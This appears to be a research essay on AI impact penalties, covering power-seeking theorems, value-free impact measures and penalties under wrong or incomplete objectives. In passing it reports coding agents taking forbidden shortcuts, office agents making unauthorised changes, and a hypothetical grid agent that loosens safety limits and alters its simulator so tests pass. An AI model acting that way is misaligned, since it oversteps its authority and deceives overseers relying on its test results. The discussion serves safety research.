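In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argued that this doesn't establish the premise needed for the catastrophe argument, which is that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad had examined theorems about power-seeking earlier, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

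The theorem is mostly about avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad pointed out that an agent can preserve its own options without taking away everyone else's. Power in the theorem's sense also helps an agent benefit humanity or save the whales.

He then imagined replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 100 states and there were three others, then by the simple count the highest reward would be in Dreamland about 97% of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that all these states are effectively the same, then counting states doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown either.

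Finally, Thorstad objects to the shuffling because an agent pursues the goals it actually has. The number of other goals it might have had matters only if training could easily have produced them. For example, Thorstad mildly values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. The reverse is mathematically possible, but it was never as likely. The theorem doesn't model training, so we can't use it to infer which goals training will probably produce.

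This seems right as a criticism of the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* dealt with another weakness by extending the results to agents that aren't optimal, but applying a result about many possible goals still requires an account of which goals are likely. Turner later agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies had been misguided, though he still thought the theorems showed something interesting about the goals that agents form internally.

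Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced agents will probably learn good enough goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. An answer to an ethical question is weak evidence about how an agent will act. For example, the coding agents that Prasad and colleagues tested usually recognised the forbidden shortcut in the runs where they took it.

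Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended part of the older view. He modelled agents with randomly drawn goals and found that power is, in a real sense, useful for most of them. But when one option opens some possibilities and closes others, it may be impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The prediction that agents will pursue power is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner designed his penalty for this kind of agent, so the limits of Tarsney's result matter less here than they would for a weaker agent. The result still assumes ignorance about the agent's goals, and Thorstad attacks that assumption.

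If Thorstad is right, the case for the penalty is weaker, though the penalty may still work. Fewer agents would seek catastrophic power than Turner supposed, so the penalty would guard against a rarer danger, and designers would have less reason to accept a less useful agent in exchange. The penalty would protect against the remaining dangerous agents only if catastrophes come about *through* gains in power. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern how many goals favour keeping options open, not how disasters happen, and Thorstad's objections don't refute it. Krakovna's virus laboratory example challenges it more directly, because it describes a catastrophe that a perfect penalty on power would allow.

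## Whether impact can be measured without human values

Turner penalised power partly so that designers wouldn't have to describe human values. Describing them is harder to avoid when designers penalise changes in the world, because they must decide which changes to count and how much weight to give each. Critics argue that nobody can do that without drawing on what people care about. If they are right, specifying "change little" may not be much simpler than specifying "do nothing bad", and impact penalties lose much of their appeal.

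### Shifting the planets

Stuart Armstrong proposed many of the early impact measures, but in 2021 he argued that words like "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values. He imagined an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial change in comparison.

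If impact is mass times distance, moving the Earth by one millimetre counts as much as moving every person about 15 million kilometres, roughly 40 times the distance to the Moon. This is because eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes, and the Earth weighs about 15 trillion times as much.

Changing λ doesn't help. If λ is low enough to permit the shift in orbits, the penalty for killing everyone is negligible. If λ is high, the AI has a strong reason to rebalance the planet, and it would kill everyone if that helped it do so.

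The example also weakens the argument that a limit on "impact on everything" would limit impact on everything people care about. The total includes harm to people, but if it consists mostly of planets, a limit loose enough to let the agent act at all would also let it kill everyone. Arbital describes "everything" as roughly the causal processes worth modelling on a large scale. Someone has to judge which processes those are, and planetary orbits seem to qualify.

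If designers ignored effects more than a century away, the measure would no longer count the orbits, but it would also not penalize a disaster that the AI arranged for just after that cutoff. Armstrong pointed out that people are indifferent to some very large changes that happen much sooner, such as different weather, or different children being born because different couples met, but care intensely about some much smaller ones, such as whether a particular technology gets invented.

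### Curing cancer and painting cars pink

A useful task has consequences that people want. When people ask for a cure for cancer, they expect death rates to fall, and they accept that hospitals will earn less and the population will grow. When they ask an AI to paint all cars pink, they expect the owners to notice. A simple impact measure penalizes the agent for all these effects, which gives it a reason to stop the owners from seeing their cars.

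Exempting whatever follows from completing the task would excuse the owners' surprise at their pink cars, but it would also excuse serious harm. Yudkowsky noted that an AI might paint the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, and the exemption would then cover the nanomachines as they spread and ate bystanders. People can easily separate the two effects because they mind the nanomachines and don't mind the surprise. If designers have to rely on what people mind, they lose the simplicity they wanted.

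Yudkowsky looked for a distinction that didn't depend on values. Most ways of painting a car result in its owner noticing, while few result in a spreading swarm, so designers might allow an AI to cause only the typical consequences of its task. He doubted that this was right, because an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try especially hard to prevent a radiation leak, even if a typical shutdown carries some risk of one.

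A researcher who had discussed the problem with MIRI staff suggested using a causal model instead. The agent would imagine that the cars turned pink at the chosen moment, with nothing else altered, and predict what would follow. It would then compare that prediction with what its actual plan would cause. The agent would be penalized for spreading nanomachines, which happens only under the actual plan, but not for surprising the owners, which happens in both cases. The same test would penalize an AI that cured cancer and then killed people to keep the death rate steady.

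This works well for both of Yudkowsky's examples, without any judgement about good and bad. It works less well for a task like "make money", because the money has to come from somewhere. A critic said that people would be happy for an AI to earn it by selling useful gadgets, but not by hacking a bank, running a Ponzi scheme or selling gadgets that catch fire. The researcher replied that the AI could list the effects of its plan, and that people could score them cautiously without writing down everything they value. The critic doubted that such a score could work unless it amounted to a full account of their values. The method also requires the AI to represent the world in terms that people can understand, and the researcher conceded that this was most of the problem.

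Values also matter when a task has unavoidable by-products. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, one chemical reaction leaves mostly toxic waste and another leaves only harmless waste. A penalty on the amount of change might not favour the harmless one. It would also discourage side effects that people would welcome. Lindner and colleagues noted that the general formula behind both relative reachability and AUP can reflect human values, since designers can choose which goals to include and how to weight them, but how to choose the goals and weights was still an open problem.

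### Random goals and air molecules

Turner tested random auxiliary goals in gridworlds, which contain little besides walls, objects and switches. Even a random goal there is likely to involve something important, so the experiments seemed to show that designers didn't need to choose the goals carefully. Krakovna pointed out that a real room consists mostly of details nobody cares about, and she expected random goals there to reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

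If 998 of 1,000 equally weighted goals concern the air and two concern a vase, AUP's penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.002, even if breaking it makes both vase goals impossible. Designers could give the agent senses too coarse to detect air molecules, but Krakovna noted that it might then also miss a poisonous gas.

Turner replied that AUP measures what the agent is able to do, so the current position of the air hardly matters. This is a good answer for gains in power, because taking over a laboratory full of equipment would make the agent better even at arranging air molecules. It doesn't help with the vase, whose penalty is still 0.002. To make an agent careful with vases, designers probably have to include more goals that involve things people own and use.

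Krakovna thought it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and entirely free of human values. She didn't think this mattered much, as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching an AI everything people value. One method she cited learns something close to an impact measure just from the state the world is in when the agent arrives. For example, if a vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

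### Billions of coarse facts

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to avoid irrelevant details by ignoring them from the start. Their measure, which they called "twenty billion questions", describes the world only by a long list of coarse facts. Besides the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai closing prices, they suggested the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. Two worlds count as the same if every fact on the list has the same value in both. With V for one possible set of values, the measure is

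R = the largest value of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|, over all possible V

Suppose the list contains only a normal year, a recession and a collapse. Without the AI, their probabilities are 0.70, 0.30 and 0. If the AI changes them to 0.69, 0.31 and 0, its impact is 0.01. If it makes a collapse certain, its impact is 1.

Nobody has to measure these facts, because the agent only estimates how likely each value is. The definitions can also be crude. The Shanghai closing price could be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in a world without a stock exchange. Effects that the agent can't predict mostly don't count towards its impact. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. This decides a very close election, but the AI couldn't have predicted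 which way the breakfast would push the result, so its impact counts as low.

The formula needs some repair before it can handle a long list. If a billion sets of values are equally likely without the AI, and a catastrophe could produce any of a billion other sets with equal probability, then no single probability changes by more than one in a billion, and R is almost zero. Adding up all the changes would give 2, the highest possible total, and so would detect the catastrophe. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the largest difference as one option and thought softer versions could also work.

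Designers still rely on human values when they choose which facts to put on the list. They have to leave out the AI's own electricity use, since that changes whenever the AI is on, but they can include the whole county's use if the AI's share is too small to notice. They also have to leave out the planets' positions in a billion years. A list consisting only of facts about Io would let the AI do anything on Earth, so the designers need to include plenty of facts that would change if people came to harm.

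This still requires much less than a full theory of what is good. Naiff and Goel pointed out that the facts on the list needn't matter in themselves. People may not care about the Moon for its own sake, but an AI that made it disappear would also change many things they do care about. Designers can therefore use a great many rough indicators, and an agent that is still seeking power should find it hard to keep all of them steady at once. An agent that already controlled the world could set every indicator to its expected value, so Armstrong and Levinstein intended the measure to stop an AI before it got that far.

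Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measures that don't need a list of facts. One treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell that it had ever been on. This requires no judgement about what matters, but it gives odd results. A shift in the planets' orbits would count as high impact because astronomers could detect it, while murdering a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record would count as low impact if the crime left no trace either. Another measure is how much the AI changes the expected score of many different goals. They wanted those goals to include more or less everything humans might care about, and suggested having an AI select them.

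### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

These cases help explain why Shah doubted that a measure could be objective (free of human values), safe and useful all at once. It's easy to design one that is objective and safe, such as his constant penalty for doing anything at all. That penalty seemed to fail only one of Turner's formal requirements, that impact should be a natural concept. Shah wasn't sure it failed even that one, because "Anything other than inaction has an impact" seemed more natural to him than a penalty on both gains and losses in ability.

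A useful impact measure has to allow some changes. The examples of the orbits and the pink paint suggest that choosing which changes to allow will usually involve values, at least for tasks that change a lot.

Turner thought AUP reflected some human values even though nobody had specified them. People tend to switch off an agent when they dislike what it does, and being switched off would change its ability to achieve its goals. Actions that people dislike therefore get a higher penalty. Shah agreed that this helped, but said that the more AUP relied on this effect, the less value-free it was. The effect also doesn't make the agent more useful in an emergency. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, the agent might know that people wanted it deflected and still be unable to help without incurring a prohibitive penalty.

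Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, pointed out that any computer that does important work gives off heat, which alters the weather, and changes when people do things and whom they meet. He thought an impact measure could ignore such effects only if it represented the world much as people do when they decide what is valuable. Providing that representation might take about as much human input as teaching the agent human values, in which case designers could teach the values directly and drop the impact measure. He called this an impression more than a belief, and said he couldn't convince himself that no good measure existed.

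Another critic suspected that full human values might be easier to specify than low impact. "Whatever this person wants" may have a short mathematical definition, because a general theory of agents could show how to infer any agent's goal from its behaviour. In "no undesirable side effects", the word "undesirable" stands for a great deal of detail. Nobody has produced a definition of either that works for a powerful AI, so this argument casts doubt on the claim that low impact is easier to specify more than it supports the opposite claim.

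### How much about values an agent needs to know

Turner warned against concluding too quickly that a problem requires information about values. He compared limiting an agent's impact with preventing *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its job. In simple cases, designers can prevent wireheading without describing everything they value. They can have the agent judge future outcomes by its present goal, which removes the reason to tamper whatever the goal is. Turner thought that limiting an agent to small effects might likewise require no full account of value.

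He also suggested, with low confidence, that designers might be able to choose two of three things:

- an agent that can have large effects
- no need to specify how the agent should divide the world into objects and properties
- few or no assumptions about human values

AUP would give up large effects. Turner suggested that an agent with a suitable description of the world might have large good effects and still avoid catastrophes, without knowing much about what people prefer. He didn't explain how, and the person he was talking to said they'd be surprised if it were true. The causal method for pink cars is perhaps an example, since it depends on a good description of the world and hardly at all on values. But the orbit problem shows that the description itself can contain values.

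Shah accepted Armstrong's point that "large" depends on human values, but didn't think it mattered much, because any superintelligent AI would know something about what people value, and GPT-3 already knew a great deal. Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions would decide which of two new AI designs people deployed. Shah answered that it should explain the options and ask, as a well-motivated assistant would. Doing so takes some knowledge of people, but not a theory that covers every strange case.

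This also seems to be the best reply to Filan, because needing *some* human input is very different from needing all of it. Naiff and Goel gave reasons to think that measuring impact requires less of it. The measure has to be accurate only for the low-impact actions that the agent might be allowed to take, since it doesn't matter whether a disaster scores 1,000 or 10,000. When people disagree, the designers can use the highest estimate, so that an action counts as high-impact if anyone considers it so. With enough people, though, this rule becomes too strict. Naiff and Goel mention that some believers consider even private blasphemy serious, and an agent that deferred to the most sensitive person on every question could do very little.

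A separate impact penalty may also be useful after an agent has learned a lot about values. Naiff and Goel imagined an AI that considers restraining someone it thinks might commit a crime. The AI might judge this slightly good on balance and do it, but with an impact penalty it would hold back, because restraining a person is a big step with a small and doubtful benefit. Krakovna suggested another possible advantage on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), though she said she wasn't very certain about it. If one part of the reward function explicitly covers impact, people may find it easier to see what that part is for.

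### Ranking effects for people to review

If an impact measure can't distinguish good effects from bad ones, people could make that judgment themselves. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might list all the large effects of a plan, largest first, and ask its operators about them. For a cancer cure, they would approve the lower death rate and the larger population, and the AI would then keep every other effect as small as it could. The measure would only have to be good enough that the list included every effect people would consider large.

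Listing effects for operators to review is much easier than deciding which effects to allow, and is probably the most promising use for an imperfect measure. But the order of the list matters. If the measure ranked effects by the mass they moved, the operators would read about changes to planetary orbits first and might never reach the entry on human extinction. Yudkowsky also worried that the AI might influence the operators' choices, since it would incur fewer penalties if they approved more effects.

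Users may also overlook damage when a task appears to have gone well, because success can reassure them, as Chen and colleagues warned. A list of expected damage made before the agent acts would help, provided the agent foresees the damage.

### Learning "important" from "big"

Paul Christiano thought designers should skip the hand-written measure. In comments on Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, he proposed an agent that predicts which changes a person would call problematic and avoids them. Designers would not need to list the forbidden changes. An agent that predicted poorly would be unsure about many changes and could respond by being cautious.

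Christiano then considered an agent that can learn which changes are "big" but not which are "important". If 1% of big changes are important, the agent can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner that understands "big" should predict at least this well, so it would get whatever benefit an impact measure could provide, and it could improve as it learned more. He added that learning had a better track record than working out definitions by hand, and that low impact seemed unlikely ever to have a neat definition.

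Suppose a plan involves 1,000 big changes, ten of which are important, and the agent can't tell which. If overlooking an important change is 1,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, then staying silent about any one change is, on average, as bad as asking ten unnecessary questions. The agent should therefore ask about all 1,000. It will catch the ten important changes, but 990 of its questions will be unnecessary.

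Yudkowsky expected this kind of problem. He imagined ten reviewers who can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. At 440 checks a day, they would need more than two days to review the 1,000 changes. If the agent ranked the catastrophic change 1,000th and people let the agent act before reviewing that change, they would not catch it in time. Christiano's method would need fewer checks if the agent could predict importance well, but Yudkowsky doubted that a limited AI would know enough.

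Yudkowsky's deeper worry was how the agent would generalise. People would train it on plans they had labelled, and it might learn a peculiar version of "important" that matched every label. It could then fail on a new kind of plan, much as an image classifier can mistake a certain pattern of static for an object. The agent's planner would make this more likely, because it would search for plans that the predictor didn't flag. Yudkowsky thought that if people understood the core of "low impact", they could check whether the agent had learned it, but that otherwise they would be relying on a safety system they didn't understand.

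Christiano had anticipated something similar, asking whether Yudkowsky was concerned that a predictor might find another strategy that did better than "big changes might be important" in simple settings but generalised worse. Like Yudkowsky, he had in mind the test of what happens when a weak agent with clumsy plans becomes a smart one whose plans are partly designed to look harmless. His argument shows that a good learner doesn't need a separate impact measure for the kinds of plans it was trained on, but not that it will still use the size of a change as a clue when the plans are different. A hand-written rule would at least continue to apply.

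### Language models as judges

Christiano and Yudkowsky had this exchange before modern language models existed. A language model can now produce a plain-language list of the effects of a plan that people would mind, and one commentator has argued that a later version of GPT-4 could serve as an adequate statement of human values. There is therefore much less reason to insist on a value-free measure. The orbit, cancer and air-molecule cases are no longer hard to judge, since a language model can predict that people care more about their lives than about the Earth's exact position.

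Naiff and Goel proposed using this knowledge directly. People would rate the impact of a model's actions, and designers would train a separate classifier on the ratings. This would happen after the model had learned how the world works, so that later learning was less likely to distort its representation of impact. Naiff and Goel warned that the model might still learn to manipulate the classifier.

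The system Overman and Bayati tested in 2026 comes close to this idea, because language models can serve as the overseers whose scores set its penalty. On the programming tasks, it kept harm near the targets but solved far fewer tasks, even though harmless alternatives were available. The scores evidently didn't separate harm from usefulness very well. The experiment also didn't test Yudkowsky's worry about cleverer plans, because nobody optimised the harmful changes to get past the overseers.

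*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives some evidence about what agents do with their knowledge of people. Its 201 office tasks contained traps such as an ambiguous request or a change that would set off further changes. The 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, including failed ones. The rate was 38.8% on the ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the others. It was about twice as high when a task involved linked items or several tools as when the items were independent. Shah's well-motivated assistant would have asked about the ambiguous requests, but these agents often guessed. The study recorded only what the models did, so they might have recognised the problem if asked to review the plan first.

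Language models therefore make Christiano's side of the exchange look more practical, but they also strengthen Filan's case. If a model can judge whether a plan is good, designers may wonder why they should also ask how large its impact is. One reason to ask both questions is that they can catch different mistakes. A capable agent might find a persuasive argument that replacing a government would be good for everyone, but it would find it harder to argue that this was a small change. Asking about impact adds less protection if the same language model answers both questions, because a plan that misleads it about one may mislead it about the other.

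## What a penalty saves when the objective leaves something out

Every impact measure described so far either has gaps or relies on some judgement about what people value. A more modest argument for using impact penalties anyway is that designers will probably get the objective wrong, so a penalty that misses some harms could still be worth having if it prevents many others.

### Restraint while the goal is uncertain

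In machine learning, a regularizer is a term added to the training objective to keep a model from fitting limited data too closely. Matthew Barnett, whose essays on impact measures include *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), thought the same reasoning applied to an AI that is learning what people want. Early on, the AI's best guess about the goal rests on little evidence and probably contains mistakes, so the AI shouldn't reshape the world to fit it.

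Barnett imagined an AI that starts by doing laundry and dishes while it studies people. The penalty relaxes as evidence about the true goal accumulates, and the AI might eventually run a company. He didn't expect this to happen, and he wasn't very optimistic that an AI could fully learn human values.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out a mathematical version. An agent starts with only an average of the goals its designer might have. At each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true goal, and the agent pursues that goal from then on. Until then, its best policy is to maximise

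score = average reward − (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (ability under the baseline − ability now)

where "ability" means how well the agent could achieve the possible goals, averaged over all of them. This looks much like an impact penalty, with p ÷ (1 − p) in the place of λ. If the designer has a 1% chance of revealing the goal at each step, the weight is about 0.01, and at 50% it is 1. An agent that expects to learn the goal soon should therefore take more care to keep its options open. One that will never learn it can do no better than follow the average.

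The result depends on two generous assumptions: that the agent's starting objective is a fair average of what the designer might want, and that nothing the agent does can affect when the correction comes. The formula also rewards gains in ability, since a more powerful agent could serve any goal better. Turner and colleagues noted that rewarding such gains may be a bad idea in practice, because a more powerful agent might prevent people from correcting it.

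Researchers tested AUP, which penalises gains as well as losses, in two gridworlds where the agent received the true goal after ten steps. In the first, where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, AUP did better than an ordinary agent for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the second, where the agent could bump into a pacing person, it did better for only 49%, and the researchers didn't know why the results differed. AUP also did far better on the goal the designers had in mind and only slightly worse on its exact opposite. A penalty meant to protect against a mistaken goal should have this effect, though the result comes from a very small world.

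### An estate of 81 hectares

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a different mistake, in which the objective is accurate but incomplete. People value several attributes of the world and want more of each. These attributes all draw on shared resources, so past some point an agent can increase one only by reducing another. The stated objective includes only some of them.

A made-up example with three attributes shows what happens. An agent manages an estate of 81 hectares, where people value the strawberry fields, a wood, and a marsh that absorbs floodwater:

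value = √fields + √wood + √marsh

The square roots mean that each extra hectare of something matters less than the one before. The land starts as 1 hectare of strawberries, 36 of wood, 36 of marsh and 8 unused. The agent, whose objective includes only strawberries, plants the unused land first and then takes equal amounts from the wood and the marsh.

| Fields | Wood | Marsh | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
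| 1 | 36 | 36 | 13.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 15.0 |
| 31 | 25 | 25 | 15.6 |
| 49 | 16 | 16 | 15.0 |
| 63 | 9 | 9 | 13.9 |
| 81 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |

At first, people benefit from the agent pursuing the incomplete objective, even after it starts cutting down trees. Eventually each new hectare of strawberries is worth less to them than the woodland and marsh it replaces, but the agent keeps planting.

The last row illustrates the first theorem, that unnamed attributes end up at their minimum if the optimisation settles. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could take a little more from it to improve something it was told to care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that whether this is bad depends on how bad the minimum is. On the estate, the loss stops at 9 because a wood can't have a negative area.

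Their second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Take any level of value, however low. Any incomplete objective will eventually push the world below that level if

- the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, so that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level
- at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough.

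If the first condition holds at every level of value, the loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns and increasing it always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. The theorem applies whichever attributes the designers name and however the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated it with a system that recommends online content, where people care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Naming any two of these eventually led to a loss.

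### Holding the rest still

Now suppose the agent must leave every unnamed attribute exactly as it found it. On the estate, it plants the 8 unused hectares, raises the value from 13 to 15, and stops. The restriction loses little here, since the best possible arrangement, 27 hectares of each, is worth only 15.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that if the objective ranks the named attributes as people would with everything else held fixed, then any gain in the objective is an equal gain for people, however capable the agent is.

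The restriction doesn't have to be absolute. If the agent's score is √fields minus 0.1 for each hectare taken from the wood or marsh, the agent stops at 25 hectares of strawberries. The estate is then worth about 15.5, however the agent divides the loss between wood and marsh.

The protection does require the penalty to cover things the designers never named. If they had known to mention the marsh, they could have put it in the objective. Suppose the penalty protects the wood but fails to register the marsh. The agent drains the marsh, ends up with 45 hectares of strawberries, and leaves the estate worth 12.7. This is much better than 9, which supports the modest argument, since even a penalty with a large gap prevented most of the damage. But people would have been slightly better off without the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected it to remain hard to make an agent leave a large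 and unknown set of attributes alone, and the disputes over value-free measures show why.

They also considered letting people revise the objective as the agent works. With no restriction on the agent, this guarantees nothing, because the agent could ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain between two revisions. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the agent off immediately. Revision works much better combined with the restriction. In each round, people name the attribute where a bit more resource would help most and the one where it would help least, and the agent keeps everything else fixed. On the estate, the agent would first balance the fields against the wood, at 22.5 hectares each, and then trade some marsh for whichever was scarcer. Repeated rounds approach the best arrangement.

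This is close to what Barnett had in mind, since people stop protecting each attribute only when they explain how much it matters. They still have to notice the marsh at some point, and the agent must not interfere with their revisions.

### Wrong objectives

An objective can also include everything people value but get the trade-offs wrong. Neth criticized the earlier model for covering only objectives that leave something out. In response, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that increase with every attribute people value, but at different rates.

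The theorem concerns efficient states, in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If the possible states are bounded, some objective that leaves something out will drive value down to a given level exactly when people rate some efficient state that low. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent still ends up serving as many meals as it can with no customer satisfaction.

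The estate example has the same weakness. The agent plants strawberries everywhere even when the objective is 10 × fields + wood + marsh, which includes all three attributes. A rule that protects only attributes missing from the objective would therefore do nothing. An ordinary impact penalty, which counts every change, could still help. Planting an unused hectare gains 10 points and replacing a hectare of wood gains 9, so a penalty between 9 and 10 points per changed hectare would let the agent plant unused land but stop it from replacing wood. Designers who had weighted strawberries so badly would have little idea where that narrow range lies.

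In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, and its objective is wrong about only one of the four possible settings. Their example has no impact penalty, but it's easy to add one of 0.1 for each switch moved from straight.

| Setting | Value to people | Agent's objective | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** |
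| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | **1.0** | 0.8 |

The penalty stops the agent from crashing the trains, and they go straight instead. It does this without any information about crashes, because the crash is further from the starting position than the safe setting is and scores only slightly higher under the agent's mistaken objective.

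If the penalty were the same but both switches had started in the turned position, leaving them alone would score 1.0 and straightening them only 0.7. The penalty would strengthen the agent's reason to let the trains crash, and a large enough penalty could lead even an agent with the correct objective to let them crash. So a penalty can protect against a wrong objective only where the baseline is acceptable.

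*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found the same limit when language models are trained on rewards from an automatic checker. In that analysis, a penalty for departing from a reference model limits how much the model changes but does not affect the direction of the change.

Some wrong objectives would leave an agent useless even with an impact penalty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. For example, finishing a project might earn the agent 100 points and then occupy it for 1,000 steps, while holding the project's funds earns 5 points a step. Finishing averages about 0.1 points a step, so the agent keeps the money and never finishes. An impact penalty could limit how much money the agent collects, but couldn't make it spend any.

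### How much a safe objective must contain

Designers could instead try to write an objective good enough not to need a penalty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argued that this would take an impractical amount of information. They considered consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, in the case where designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

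One definition of catastrophe starts from two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or about what people want. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and life goes on as before. The value people get in this case is the *contemporary value*, V₀. The other agent understands the world very well but pursues an arbitrary objective. It rearranges things in ways that have nothing to do with human life, leaving people with the *primordial value*, V̄, which is close to zero. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold V† set between V̄ and V₀.

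For a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold on average, its objective must satisfy

information about people's preferences ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

- The left side is the number of bits the objective contains about what people want.
- p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.
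- V̄ + σ̄/2 is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, or roughly what people could expect from an arbitrary objective.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are: D(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It grows as an arbitrary objective becomes less likely to lead anywhere safe.

The factor 1/p is there because any good outcome the objective describes may turn out to be impossible. The objective therefore has to rank enough alternatives correctly to include one the agent can achieve. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the objective has to rank about a million of them.

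With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective worth 0.001, D is about 4 bits. At p = 1/1,000,000, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggested that specifying one outcome, a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a *safe* outcome takes a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe, and nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are.

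The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relaxed this by grouping outcomes that people value equally, and argued that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. That condition seems to be the weakest step. If a group contains 3 million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent can reach at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the factor of a million almost disappears. A group such as "the trains arrive and nobody is hurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes. So the theorem is better evidence that a safe objective has to generalise well than that nobody can write one.

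The main example is easier to accept than the numbers. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. A clumsy agent can do little damage, since nobody would accept its code. A very capable one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall until there is a catastrophic blackout. If this flaw were patched, the agent could still use the most similar strategy that hadn't been blocked.

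The theorem does not fully apply to an impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline. It assumes that the objective depends on the environment only through people's preferences, but this penalty also depends directly on how the world would have been without the agent. People have already shaped that world to suit themselves, so telling the agent to keep it roughly the same conveys a lot about their preferences.

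### Some capability, but not too much

Marklund and colleagues also proved that a poor objective can be useful to a restrained agent. Their agent maximises

κ × expected score − distance from default behaviour

The default is a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. A larger κ means a weaker restraint, so κ works like 1/λ. The result is called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can convey, some objective within that limit, combined with some κ above zero, leaves people better off than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the default policies sometimes turn out better than others.

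The proof uses an objective that combines a weak signal of people's preferences with random noise. At κ = 0 the agent follows the default, and raising κ slightly shifts it towards options the objective rates highly. The noise favours good and bad options equally, so the weak signal makes the first small shift an improvement on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way for designers to find the right κ. It also shows only that *some* poor objective works, and one that is systematically wrong might make things worse from the start. The restraint applies to the agent's behaviour rather than its effects on the world, so it is related to impact penalties but closer to methods that keep an agent near a trusted policy.

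The estate follows the same pattern, with its value rising from 13 to 15.6 and then falling to 9. If capability is the amount of wood and marsh the agent is able to convert, the benefit of a penalty depends on it as follows:

| Land the agent can convert | No penalty | Penalty covers the wood only | Penalty covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 22 hectares | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
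| All 72 hectares | 9.0 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

The penalty makes the result slightly worse for a weak agent. For a strong one, the full penalty saves 6 points, but overlooking the marsh reduces that saving by 2.3. A penalty therefore becomes more valuable as the agent becomes more capable, but its gaps also do more harm. The table also assumes that the stronger agent finds no new gaps, which is optimistic because the disguised seizure got past the measure.

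*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a scale for comparing such losses. The top is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The bottom is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as a Minecraft world of carefully built cities being reduced to air. A result is η-catastrophic if its value falls at least a fraction η of the way from top to bottom. A broken vase lowers the value by only a tiny fraction of that distance.

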